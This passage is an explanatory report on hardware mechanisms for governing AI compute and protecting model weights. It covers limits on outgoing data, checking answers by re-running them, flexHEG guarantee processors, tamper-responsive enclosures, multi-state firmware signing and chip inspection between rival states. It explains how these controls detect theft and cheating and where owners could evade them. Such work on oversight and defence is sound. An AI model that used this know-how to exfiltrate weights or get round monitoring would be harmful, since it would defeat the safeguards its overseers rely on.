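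Nvidia advertises a 2% loss of performance, but the loss was larger in 12 of the 14 combinations and averaged about 4%. It was smaller with long prompts because much of the loss comes from a delay each time the processor sends work to the AI chip, and that delay is a smaller share of the total time when each piece of work is larger. Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual requests.

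A four per cent overhead seems modest for protecting a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The result does not apply to Hopper, which has no direct encrypted path, or to Vera Rubin, which encrypts links among many more chips. It also covers only inference, and training uses those links much more heavily.

Confidential computing can conflict with other governance mechanisms. To prevent leaks, Nvidia's chips disable their detailed performance counters in this mode and let the server's management system read only basic information about the chip's health. A regulator who wanted the same chips to report detailed activity for workload classification would need a separate protected channel, such as a secure meter that signs totals without exposing finer readings.

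### What companies have adopted

Microsoft and Google already rent out H100s in confidential mode, so any customer with a suitable workload can use the sequence above. It is unclear whether leading laboratories run their most valuable models this way, because they publish little about their security. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, personally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. If that is right, most of them had yet to reach the level at which RAND calls for confidential computing.

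Anthropic has been more specific about a different SL4 measure. In May 2025 it said its new security controls included preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its model weights. Work on the highest level, SL5, has also begun, with a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers AI data centres. The standard gives laboratories and cloud companies a target, but the hardest requirements may take years to meet.

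### Limiting how fast data can leave

Output-rate limits take advantage of the fact that weights are very large and text is very small. If W is the size of the weights and r is the maximum rate at which data can leave, copying all the weights takes at least:

time = W / r

If outgoing data is limited to 1 MB/s, stealing 1 TB of weights takes 1 million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Without the limit, a 1 GB/s connection could carry the same data in about 17 minutes. The limit gives the security team days instead of minutes to notice the theft and cut the connection, but it does not prevent theft.

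A thief may not need the full 1 TB. Models often work reasonably well with each weight shortened to 4 bits, and part of a model may be useful by itself. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the size in memory. The table shows the effect of this assumption.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
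| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 40 KB/s | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1.6 KB/s | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's example for SL4, in which the data leaving in a year can total no more than 5% of the weights' size. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance through cables that cannot carry more, because an intruder who takes over a server could change a limit set in software. The limit has to cover all outgoing connections together. It doesn't have to slow incoming data, so the operator can load a new model quickly, unlike with a cap on a pod's links in both directions.

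Some of the experts thought rate limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because companies use models in different ways. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second for its users, at about 4 bytes each, has a legitimate output of 40 KB/s, which is 25 times the limit in RAND's example. A company could apply that limit to a site that only trains models, since very little has to leave it, but not to a busy public service.

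The limit for a public service has to be even looser when it covers many servers. If 1,000 such servers shared one outgoing connection, their legitimate text would total 40 MB/s, enough to carry 1 TB in about seven hours. It is therefore better to limit the traffic from each server or small group that holds a copy of the weights, and to watch for unusual traffic from many of them at once.

Researchers inside a laboratory need a different arrangement because they often run experimental code on the weights. RAND suggests allowing each researcher 1 GB of output per month and capping the number of accounts, for example at 50. If all 50 used their full allowance, 600 GB would leave each year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. RAND's example of a total limit for this kind of access is 1% a year, so the individual allowances are safe only if the total limit overrides them.

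### Checking that outgoing answers are genuine

A public service has to send out a lot of text, so its operator also needs to know that the model produced it. Otherwise an intruder who controlled the server could disguise weights as answers. RAND recommends automatic alerts for unusual volumes, very long connections and large amounts of output that no human could read. It also proposes passing all traffic through simple, specialised hardware that can handle only requests to the model.

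These measures might not detect stolen data that looks like ordinary text. A stronger check is to repeat some of the work. A gateway outside the server records each prompt and answer and picks a few at random. A separate trusted machine then runs those prompts through the same model with the same settings, and its answers should match the recorded ones.

Even a very low sampling rate would catch a large theft. If an average answer takes up 2 KB, 1 TB fills at least 500 million answers. A gateway that tested one answer in a million would test about 500 of them. Even if each test had only a 1% chance of recognising an altered answer, the chance of at least one detection would be:

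1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99.3%

A thief could hide less data in each answer to make it harder to recognise, but would then need more answers, which would give the gateway more chances to detect one.

As with re-runs of training, the main difficulty is that small hardware variations can make honest results differ. Here, a tiny difference may change which word the model chooses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines ways to control this variation, which matters because data could be hidden within whatever variation the checker tolerates. If a service sends 100 million answers a day and the checker tests one in a million, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about one false alert per day from 100 tests, few enough for staff to investigate. The gateway would also see users' conversations, so it needs its own confidential computing or strict rules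 on what it keeps.

Neither rate limits nor matching answers can stop distillation, in which someone trains an imitation of a model on its genuine answers. The usual defences are to limit how much each account can request and to monitor for coordinated accounts.

### When the chip's owner is the adversary

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential computing should resist "basic physical attacks", such as a device that records traffic on a connector, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". RAND's first condition for SL4 is stricter because it requires the trusted execution environment to protect against physical attacks. RAND said in 2024 that the trusted execution environments on AI chips lacked this protection.

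In 2025, researchers used physical attacks to obtain attestation keys from widely used trusted execution environments. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist such attacks.

That answer is defensible for a commercial cloud. The data centre has guards and access logs, the cloud company would lose customers if it attacked their models, and a developer can choose which sites to trust. Governance mechanisms often cannot rely on any of this, because the chip's owner may be the adversary.

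A stolen attestation key is especially damaging because the developer's key server relies on attestation to decide which machines can decrypt the weights, and it could no longer distinguish a protected machine from an imitation. To reduce the risk, the developer can release decryption keys only to registered machines at sites that it or an inspector has examined, and stop trusting any machine whose seals are broken. Timing a machine's replies can help confirm that it is at the registered site, but this check also relies on a device key, so it does not provide independent evidence if that key has leaked too.

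Weights also need stronger physical protection than usage records because a thief has to breach only one machine that receives them. An owner who wants to hide a large training run, by contrast, has to defeat the meters on thousands of chips, so an attack that takes weeks per chip may be too slow.

In the minimally adversarial setting, such as a large cloud company in the developer's own country, current confidential computing with ordinary site security is probably adequate. If a data centre's owner might cheat in secret, inspectors need regular access and some way to check that nobody has opened the servers. If a state openly seizes a data centre, current products cannot reliably protect weights already loaded there. The developer can refuse to release more keys and avoid sending its most capable models to sites that a state might plausibly seize.

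Firmware updates can correct software flaws in existing chips, but they cannot add a physical barrier. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced before states can rely on their built-in security features. For SL5, RAND proposes a specialised device that keeps the weights permanently inside a sealed enclosure, allows only inference and limited fine-tuning, and has no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no implementation in 2024.

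## A guarantee processor in a tamper-responsive enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) design seals an AI chip and a smaller "guarantee processor" in one enclosure. The guarantee processor observes the AI chip's work and either signs claims about it or enforces rules on it. RAND's proposed device for SL5 would seal a chip only to protect the weights inside. A flexHEG unit could do that too, but its designers mainly want it to replace a trusted human inspector where states could not agree on one.

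The idea came from David Dalrymple of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) outlined a design for it and expressed confidence that some version was feasible. ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, published in April 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, covers the uses and the politics, while *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

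### What a unit contains

Each enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. In the fullest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check who sent incoming data, encrypt outgoing data for a particular recipient, and sign it. It can also read parts of the AI chip's memory and monitor the instructions the chip receives. Unlike the AI chip, the guarantee processor would be open source and simple enough for outsiders to audit.

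Units form a cluster by exchanging session keys, much as chips would under an interconnect cap. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each sender uses a single key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many chips. An attacker who broke into one unit could therefore read or forge traffic from every unit whose key it held. To make forgery harder, each sender can occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with its device key.

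Signed messages let the units keep a joint count of the computation behind a model. Each unit keeps a table with one row per unit:

1. After starting with an empty memory, the unit gives itself a new session number and sets its own row to zero.
2. It adds its AI chip's operations to that row as they happen.
3. It attaches the whole table to any data it sends.
4. When it receives a table, it adds any rows it lacks. For rows it already has, it keeps the larger number.

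Suppose unit A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to unit B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the table, A has 2,000 in its own row and 1,000 in B's, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A table for a million units would take about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

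The count would be useless if an owner could export a half-trained model and bring it back as fresh "training data" with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to confirm where outside data came from, or hold the data back for a set period. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (They count ten restarts, which gives 30 months.)

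### Signing claims or enforcing rules

In the claims-only version, the owner can run anything. The guarantee processor signs statements such as "this model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations", and the owner decides whether to send them to anyone. The detailed records can stay inside the unit. If the owner sends nothing, or sends a statement that shows a violation, the other parties must decide how to respond.

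In the enforcing version, the guarantee processor blocks any work that would break a rule, so nobody needs a report. But Petrie and colleagues point out that the regulator must then write software that can judge every future workload. When units only sign claims, the owner can structure an unusual job so that its compliance is easy to prove.

*Binding commitments* are a compromise between the two. An owner voluntarily places its chips under a rule for a fixed period and cannot cancel it early. The units can prove to others that the rule is in force. Two rival states could each commit a tenth of their chips at a time, so that neither has to take the whole risk first. If both promised to renew well before each period ended, a failure to renew would give the other side some warning.

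The version determines how strong the enclosure has to be. A tamper-evident case may be enough for claims about past work. The version that enforces rules and commitments about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure that disables the AI chip before anyone can remove its controls. Otherwise, the owner could end a commitment at any time by opening the case, disconnecting the guarantee processor and continuing to use the AI chip.

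In Dalrymple's original version, units would only enforce an agreed set of rules. They would do this automatically and report to nobody, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot detect its user's intentions, since a search for security flaws in a program looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. New enclosures would also need occasional inspections until they had proved reliable, and inspectors would need a register of owners and sites.

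### The interlock

A guarantee processor that sits beside an AI chip has to rely on readings that the owner might falsify. Designers can avoid much of this problem with an interlock, a component on the chip's data path that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the chip. An interlock can observe or block this traffic without relying on details of the chip's internal design, so it is easier to adapt to chips from different makers.

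The drawback is that the interlock has to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt the data on each possible path:

| Path | Data rate | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the AI chip and its memory | About 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| NVLink connections to other AI chips | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe connection, which leads to the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

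These are rough figures, and dedicated encryption circuits could reduce them.

Petrie and Aarne favour the slowest path, with the network card as the interlock. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and Nvidia's chips can work with cards from other companies. Amazon uses its own Nitro cards as a security boundary in its cloud.

A network card does not carry traffic over NVLink, which connects the 72 AI chips in an Nvidia NVL72 rack. To check work inside the rack, the card would have to read the chips' memory over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings. They add that, at the time of writing, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory this way. A network-card interlock would therefore provide good evidence of how racks work together but weaker evidence of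 what happens inside each one.

To check the computation itself, the operator's software would declare each operation as it happened, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 main processing blocks in a Blackwell chip, so it could repeat roughly one operation in 192. They estimate that an AI chip runs about ten kernels (small programs that each perform one large operation) per second, or 864,000 a day. If an owner misreported one kernel in a thousand, the chance that a day's sample would miss them all is:

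(191/192)<sup>864</sup> ≈ 1.1%

Even a small amount of cheating on one chip would probably be discovered within a day, as long as the guarantee processor was reading genuine data.

Storing all these declarations is harder. At 1 KB per kernel, a job on 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB of records every second, so the units would have to summarise them continually, as they do with the table of counts. Petrie and Aarne think automatic checking of such records is the most significant breakthrough available, but say it needs substantial research first.

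### One rule from agreement to enforcement

Suppose that nine states agree to ban training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless they jointly approve them, and that any six of the nine can change the rules.

1. Engineers write the rule into open-source firmware. Chip owners can compile the code themselves and confirm that it produces the same file.
2. Each state that approves the update signs the file's hash with its private key.
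3. Operators load the file and signatures. If a site is cut off from the internet, it can receive them through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so nothing can leak out.
4. The guarantee processor compares the signatures with its stored list of approved signers, ignores duplicates, and installs the update if at least six are valid.
5. Every three months, the unit needs a new signed licence that states the oldest firmware version still allowed. Without a current licence, or with firmware that is too old, the guarantee processor stops the AI chip.
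6. A developer starts a training run, and the units exchange their tables of counts.
7. If the next operation would take the total above 10<sup>26</sup>, the guarantee processors block it. This does no damage to the chips, so the developer can apply for approval and resume.

An owner who dislikes a new rule can keep the old firmware until the current licence expires. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months, three times the limit. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but give operators more work.

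The agreement could require fewer signatures for minor changes, such as adjusting the threshold within a preset range, than for new firmware. An update can also change the list of signers, which would allow a tenth state to join. But six states could also remove the other three, unless the designers made part of the update procedure permanent.

### Detecting an intrusion

The enclosure usually detects tampering with a sensing mesh, a thin conductor that runs back and forth through its walls. Cutting or drilling into a wall changes the conductor's electrical resistance or its capacitance, the amount of charge it can hold. A circuit measures these values continuously and can trigger the tamper response when they change.

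**Radio monitoring** measures how radio signals travel inside the enclosure. Pushing a tool through the wall or altering the wall changes how the signals travel. This could be useful for air-cooled units, which cannot be completely sealed. The prototype cited by Petrie and Aarne had so far detected only metallic probes, so its ability to detect other materials was unknown.

Additional sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading sensors around the enclosure and letting each trigger the response independently, so an attacker cannot disable the protection by defeating one part.

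**Backup power.** The sensors have to work while the unit is unplugged, so they need a battery. In the 2024 design, losing battery power also triggers the tamper response, so an attacker can't get around the sensors by waiting for the battery to run down. However, an honest owner can trigger the response by leaving a unit in a warehouse for too long. If the battery is outside the enclosure, the owner can replace it without breaking the seal.

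**Keys derived from the enclosure.** A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key by measuring small, random variations in a manufactured object. If the object is the mesh in the enclosure wall, damage to the wall changes the measurements and the unit can no longer produce the key. This works without a battery.

However, producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow for attacks that require a response within milliseconds. A PUF is therefore best combined with active sensors. Losing the key disables the AI chip only if the chip depends on something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne note that one leaked copy of the firmware could then be enough to restart every chip of that type, so a PUF alone is not a secure way to enforce rules against a state.

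### Erasing keys and disabling the chip

When the sensors detect an intrusion, the unit erases its private keys and any confidential data. This protects the model weights and stops the unit from signing further claims. Each unit can also send a regular "all OK" signal, so that inspectors know to investigate if the signal stops.

Erasing the keys does not stop the AI chip from computing, so the enforcing version also has to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

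- **Capacitors** can store charge during normal operation and release it as a damaging voltage through critical circuits. This requires no changes to the AI chip, so it is suitable for retrofitting.
- **Antifuses** are tiny connections that start open and close permanently when a high voltage passes through them. Designers could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip and make its circuits stop working once they close. This should be very hard to reverse, but only a new chip design can include it.
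- **Nanothermite**, a material that burns at a very high temperature, could destroy parts of the chip. Manufacturers could add it when they package the chip, but it would complicate production and could be dangerous if badly designed.

### Certified modules and the problem of heat

Tamper-responsive enclosures already exist for hardware security modules, small sealed computers that store keys and perform cryptography for customers such as banks. The US standard FIPS 140 rates their protection, with level 4 the highest. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM module had been broken. The manufacturers reveal little about how the protection works, so outsiders cannot easily assess it.

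The designers have become less optimistic about these enclosures. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best ones. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, though the cost per device was unknown. A high cost per device would still help against attacks on thousands of chips, but not against the theft of weights from a single unit.

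AI chips are harder to seal than security modules because they have more connections and produce far more heat. If heat leaves a chip through a solid layer, the temperature difference across the layer is:

difference = P × L / (A × k)

Here P is the chip's power, L the thickness of the layer, A its area and k how well the material conducts heat. Petrie and colleagues consider a 700 W chip with an area of 820 mm<sup>2</sup> under 2 cm of copper. The temperature difference across the copper is about 43°C, which is manageable. But a sensing mesh also needs insulation between its conductors. Ordinary plastic conducts heat about 2,000 times worse than copper, so by the same formula a plastic layer only 0.1 mm thick would need a difference of more than 400°C to carry the same heat. Newer chips such as the B200 produce more heat, up to 1,200 W.

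The alternative is to put the cooling equipment inside the enclosure too. Pipes could carry coolant through the wall, or a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant crosses the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a wall of metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors would monitor the foam's shape.

### Repairs and false trips

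Security modules can stay sealed for years, but large AI clusters need frequent attention. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, more than eight times a day. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians can solve some of these problems without touching the chip, but they cannot open a sealed unit to repair the rest.

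If each enclosure contains one AI chip, technicians can replace the whole unit if the chip fails. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack, but they are more likely to contain a failed chip. If 3% of chips fail each year, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one failure within a year is 22% for an enclosure with eight chips and 89% for one with 72.

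A sealed rack of 72 chips would lose about ten in five years, so it would need spares. Spares work well in Nvidia's racks, where switches connect all the chips to one another. They are harder to use in Google's clusters, which connect chips in a grid and have to route traffic around a failed one.

The tamper sensors add a new kind of failure because they can trip by mistake. If each of 100,000 enclosures did so once a century on average, there would be 1,000 false trips a year, or almost three a day. There would be about 82 during a 30-day training run that used all the units. If every false trip destroyed a chip worth $30,000, the annual loss would be $30 million, and the number of failed chips would rise by a third, from 3,000 to 4,000 a year.

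Larger enclosures would reduce the number of false trips but not the total number of chips disabled. At the same trip rate per enclosure, 100,000 chips housed 72 to an enclosure would have only about 14 false trips a year, but each would disable 72 chips.

These averages also hold only if false trips are independent. A cooling failure could push the temperature sensors in an entire hall past their limits at once, and a saboteur might try to cause one. Petrie and colleagues list a tolerable false-positive rate and resistance to mass triggering among their requirements, and say that testing should prioritize the false-positive rate.

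One compromise would be to erase the keys if a single sensor were triggered, and to destroy the chip only if several were triggered. An authority could return a unit with erased keys to service by inspecting and re-registering it. This would prevent many expensive mistakes, but it conflicts with the aim of letting every sensor act alone. An attacker who disabled some of the sensors might be able to prevent the chip's destruction.

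### Retrofitting or building new chips

| Approach | Estimated lead time | Security |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware for processors already on the AI chip or beside it | 2 to 4 years, if integration is straightforward | Limited by the existing hardware |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 2 to 4 years, on the same condition | Depends heavily on the enclosure, because the parts are easier to separate |
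| FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips are no longer useful at the frontier | Strongest, with the best access to data |

The lead times come from Petrie and Aarne. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, gives a slightly more optimistic estimate for retrofitting. Under that estimate, engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

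Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. By their estimate, a project begun when they published in April 2025 would have been ready between April 2027 and April 2029, so it would have met that aim only if almost everything went well.

They expect a project outside the chip companies to cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, before the work of combining them:

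- 2 to 10 for the enclosure
- 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor
- about 24 for recording workloads
- at least 14 for checking the records against rules

This budget covers only a tamper-evident enclosure, so it would pay for the claims-only version. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an enclosure able to withstand an open attack by a state could be a separate project, and that governments with classified knowledge might be better placed to judge whether it is feasible.

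The cost of each unit is unknown, but Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances ($300 to $600 on a $30,000 chip), 5% if regulation required it ($1,500), and 20% with strong political support ($6,000).

Retrofitting also leaves a period in which someone could divert AI chips before they receive their guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues suggest cryptographically pairing each AI chip with its guarantee processor, so that the chip cannot run without it. This would probably require the chipmaker's help, which retrofitting is partly meant to avoid.

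Early prototypes have focused on monitoring the AI chip. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that they were trying to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The hardware designs and software would all be open source, and the prototype would not meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use in detail. They leave it to future work to build an enclosure for data-centre chips and have independent experts try to break it. The prototypes therefore support the case for monitoring, but they provide little evidence that an enclosure could protect a 1,200 W chip from a state.

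### Objections to compulsory updates

Compulsory updates would let whoever controls the signatures tighten the rules after customers have bought their chips. The designers' main safeguard is to require signatures from several states. They also propose a *baseline ruleset*, a permanent minimum of permitted uses. A unit without a current licence would fall back to these uses instead of stopping. For example, it could still run anything in a small cluster, or models the authorities had approved as safe.

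Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the baseline is hard to set. A generous one lets owners ignore later rules, while a strict one gives them little protection. No one could repair a security flaw in the baseline without the owners' cooperation, either.

A stronger safeguard would ban certain kinds of update, such as one that forced units to report to a government, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers this unlikely to work in early versions. Designers would have to define ideas like "backdoor" in a formal language and write firmware to enforce the ban, with no chance to correct mistakes later. The overview concludes that the best protection for owners' privacy is probably to have units sign claims, and perhaps binding commitments, without compulsory updates.

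Critics also fear surveillance. The designers reply that flexHEG would apply only to data-centre chips, not personal devices, and that governments could already order cloud companies to monitor their customers. That is true, but monitoring through companies takes effort and involves people who can object or leak. The overview concedes that the power to set rules on the chips would take little effort to use.

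A faulty update could also disable large numbers of chips. Petrie and colleagues leave open how units could recover from such an update without giving attackers a way to restore old firmware.

### Objections to permanent disabling

The designers say that attackers could not remotely trigger the self-destruct mechanism in every AI chip as a form of sabotage. The tamper sensors and the response would be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so an attacker who took over the firmware could not use it to destroy the chips.

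In the enforcing version, the states that sign the licences can still stop chips remotely by refusing to renew, as with offline licensing. This shutdown is reversible, but it could be just as disruptive while it lasted.

The separation also does not protect against a hidden trigger added during design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne consider this kind of sabotage, and defending against it depends on whether rival states can inspect the factory. A state that finds the risk unacceptable could still use the claims-only version, which needs no destructive parts, and accept regular inspections of the seals instead.

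## Hardware that rival states could both trust

Suppose China owns a data centre full of Nvidia chips and has agreed with the United States not to train models above a certain size. American inspectors might trust signed reports from those chips, but China could suspect the American designers of adding a hidden function for spying or sabotage. If the data centre used Huawei chips, the Americans would have to rely on reports signed by Chinese hardware. A flexHEG unit has the same problem, because either state might distrust whoever designs and makes the guarantee processor.

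The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues treats this problem in most detail. It draws on 18 expert interviews and has not yet had formal peer review. It covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and it divides verification into four claims:

- The owner's chips really did the work that the owner declared.
- The declared work obeyed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
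- The owner has no large undeclared clusters.

A violator will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of exposing a lie about any of the first three claims but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the chance of catching a violator would be about 30%, even if the chips in declared data centres were perfectly trustworthy.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the AI chips, taps on the network between them, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The chips' security features could give the most precise evidence, but they require the most trust in the hardware.

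Current AI chips are not secure enough for rival states to both trust them. According to Baker and colleagues, leading AI chips lack a dedicated security module, and their makers rarely invite outside experts to attack a design before release. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and roots of trust. Flaws in a chip's circuits are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

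### A design that both sides can examine

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG series, describes three ways to reach a design that rivals could accept.

The quickest way to produce hardware that rival states could both trust is to adapt an existing design after an international review. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for roots of trust, and Shavit recommended open roots of trust as a useful first step in 2023. Bellemare notes that open hardware lags far behind the best commercial chips, so this approach suits a small security module better than a whole AI chip. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the module controls the chip around it and is not a decoy.

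A published design can still be harmful. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two public American encryption standards. Their second approach is therefore for engineers from both sides to develop a new design together and justify every choice. They think this approach matters most for the enclosure, since physical security is a less mature science than cryptography and harder to prove correct.

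If the two sides cannot work together, each could supply its own security processor, built to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, or from $1,500 to $3,000 on a $30,000 chip. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, which could perhaps be placed inside two enclosures, one from each side. Either side's processor could also lock the device by producing a wrong output, so the arrangement protects against false reports better than against sabotage.

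Reviewers can look for hidden functions by attacking the design themselves, running standard test cases, or using formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a design does what its specification requires. Formal verification takes so much labour that it is practical only for small hardware designs and small programs. Linux contains millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some hypervisors (programs that keep virtual machines apart) have only tens of thousands of lines, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that such a program could be suitable for high-stakes use after extensive auditing.

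### Checking that the factory made the agreed chip

A perfect design is no protection if the factory makes something else. Chip companies already take apart finished chips to investigate faults and patent disputes, and inspectors could use the same methods:

1. They choose finished chips at random.
2. They strip away each chip's layers one at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope.
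3. Software compares the photographs with the agreed layout.
4. A further check confirms that the layout matches the design code that the reviewers approved.

Baker and colleagues list the fourth step as an open research problem. Inspectors could instead rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout, but its output can vary between runs, and running it on a single design may use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

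Bellemare describes another protection, logic encryption, in which the factory receives a locked design and the designer adds the unlocking key after manufacture. This makes it harder for a dishonest factory to tamper with the design, but it does not protect against a dishonest designer, who holds the key.

**Older manufacturing processes** would make inspection much easier. A security processor does not need the tiny transistors of an AI chip, and larger features need less magnification. Suppose that a 25 mm<sup>2</sup> security processor made on an old process needs one image point every 20 nanometres, while an 820 mm<sup>2</sup> AI chip needs one every 2 nanometres:

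| | Image points per layer | Time per layer at 100 million points a second |
|---|---|---|
| Security processor, older process | 63 billion | 10 minutes |
| AI chip, newest process | 205 trillion | 24 days |

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so a single microscope would need more than six years to photograph the AI chip. Baker and colleagues suggest photographing different layers on different copies of the chip, which would bring the time back to 24 days with 100 microscopes. They also suggest using several beams on each layer, or scanning only the parts that matter for security. More countries can run older processes than the newest ones, so rivals would also have a wider choice of factories if a chip used an older process. The AI chip would still come from an advanced factory, which is a good reason to put the verification functions on a separate chip.

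**Joint supervision** covers the period before the finished chips reach the inspectors. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras in the factory, a representative of each major bloc on site at all times, and machines that cannot switch to a different design without an international official's permission. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor, each at a randomly assigned site.

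The chips still have to be protected from tampering after they leave the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose shipping them in tamper-evident packaging and giving each customer a random mix, so that nobody could arrange to buy a particular altered batch. A register would record each chip's owner and location, inspectors would visit a random selection of chips, and a trusted facility would destroy failed units. Chips could also log when they were switched off, since an owner would probably need to switch a chip off to tamper with it.

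### How many chips to inspect

The sampling formula for audits applies here too, with *f* now the share of chips that someone has altered. If 1% are altered and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

This assumes that the inspection always detects an altered chip. If it detects only half of them, the chance falls to 78%, and inspectors need to sample about 600 chips to get back to 95%. The table gives the sample sizes for a fleet of 100,000 chips.

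| Altered chips in the fleet | Sample for a 95% chance, if inspection never misses | Sample for a 95% chance, if it misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 29 | 59 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 300 | 600 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,950 | 5,900 |
| 10 (0.01%) | 26,000 | 52,000 |

The number of inspections needed to detect a given share of altered chips hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so 300 inspections are about as informative for a million chips as for 100,000. Aarne and Petrie instead propose testing one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 compromised devices has a 63% chance of discovery, meaning that at least one is tested. (Their footnote mislabels this as the chance that none is tested.) Testing three in 1,000 would raise the chance of discovery to 95%.

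Sampling is a strong defence against secret training runs but a very weak one against theft of a model's weights. An owner would need about 3,800 altered H100s at peak speed to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. If those chips were part of a fleet of 100,000, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one. A thief may need only one altered chip, which the same sample would have a 0.3% chance of including.

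Full imaging destroys the chip, so a sample of 300 AI chips would cost about $9 million in hardware alone. A larger sample would not help detect a kind of alteration that the microscope cannot show, because every altered chip would pass. Inspectors also need to take some of their sample from working data centres, because factory inspections cannot detect changes made later.

### Who holds the keys

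A chip that matches its design can still produce false evidence if the wrong party controls its keys. Chipmakers normally sign the firmware for their own products and certify the device keys. In an agreement between rivals, this would let a chipmaker on one side approve new firmware for the other side's chips, or certify a fake chip as genuine.

**Generating device keys.** Even if a chip generates its own device key, its designer could have weakened the source of random numbers to make the key predictable. As a possible defence, each state could enter a secret random number during a supervised registration, and the chip would combine both with its own number. Neither state could then predict the key, even if it had designed the source of randomness. This doesn't help if the chip has a hidden way to leak the finished key, so the inspections have to come first.

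Baker and colleagues suggest transferring the authority to approve firmware from the chipmaker to a verifier that the parties choose. The chip would then accept only firmware signed by the new signers. If both states had to sign every version, neither could secretly change what the chips report, but either could block an urgent security fix. Adding a neutral third signer and requiring any two of the three signatures would break such a deadlock, but a state might then have to accept firmware it had refused to sign.

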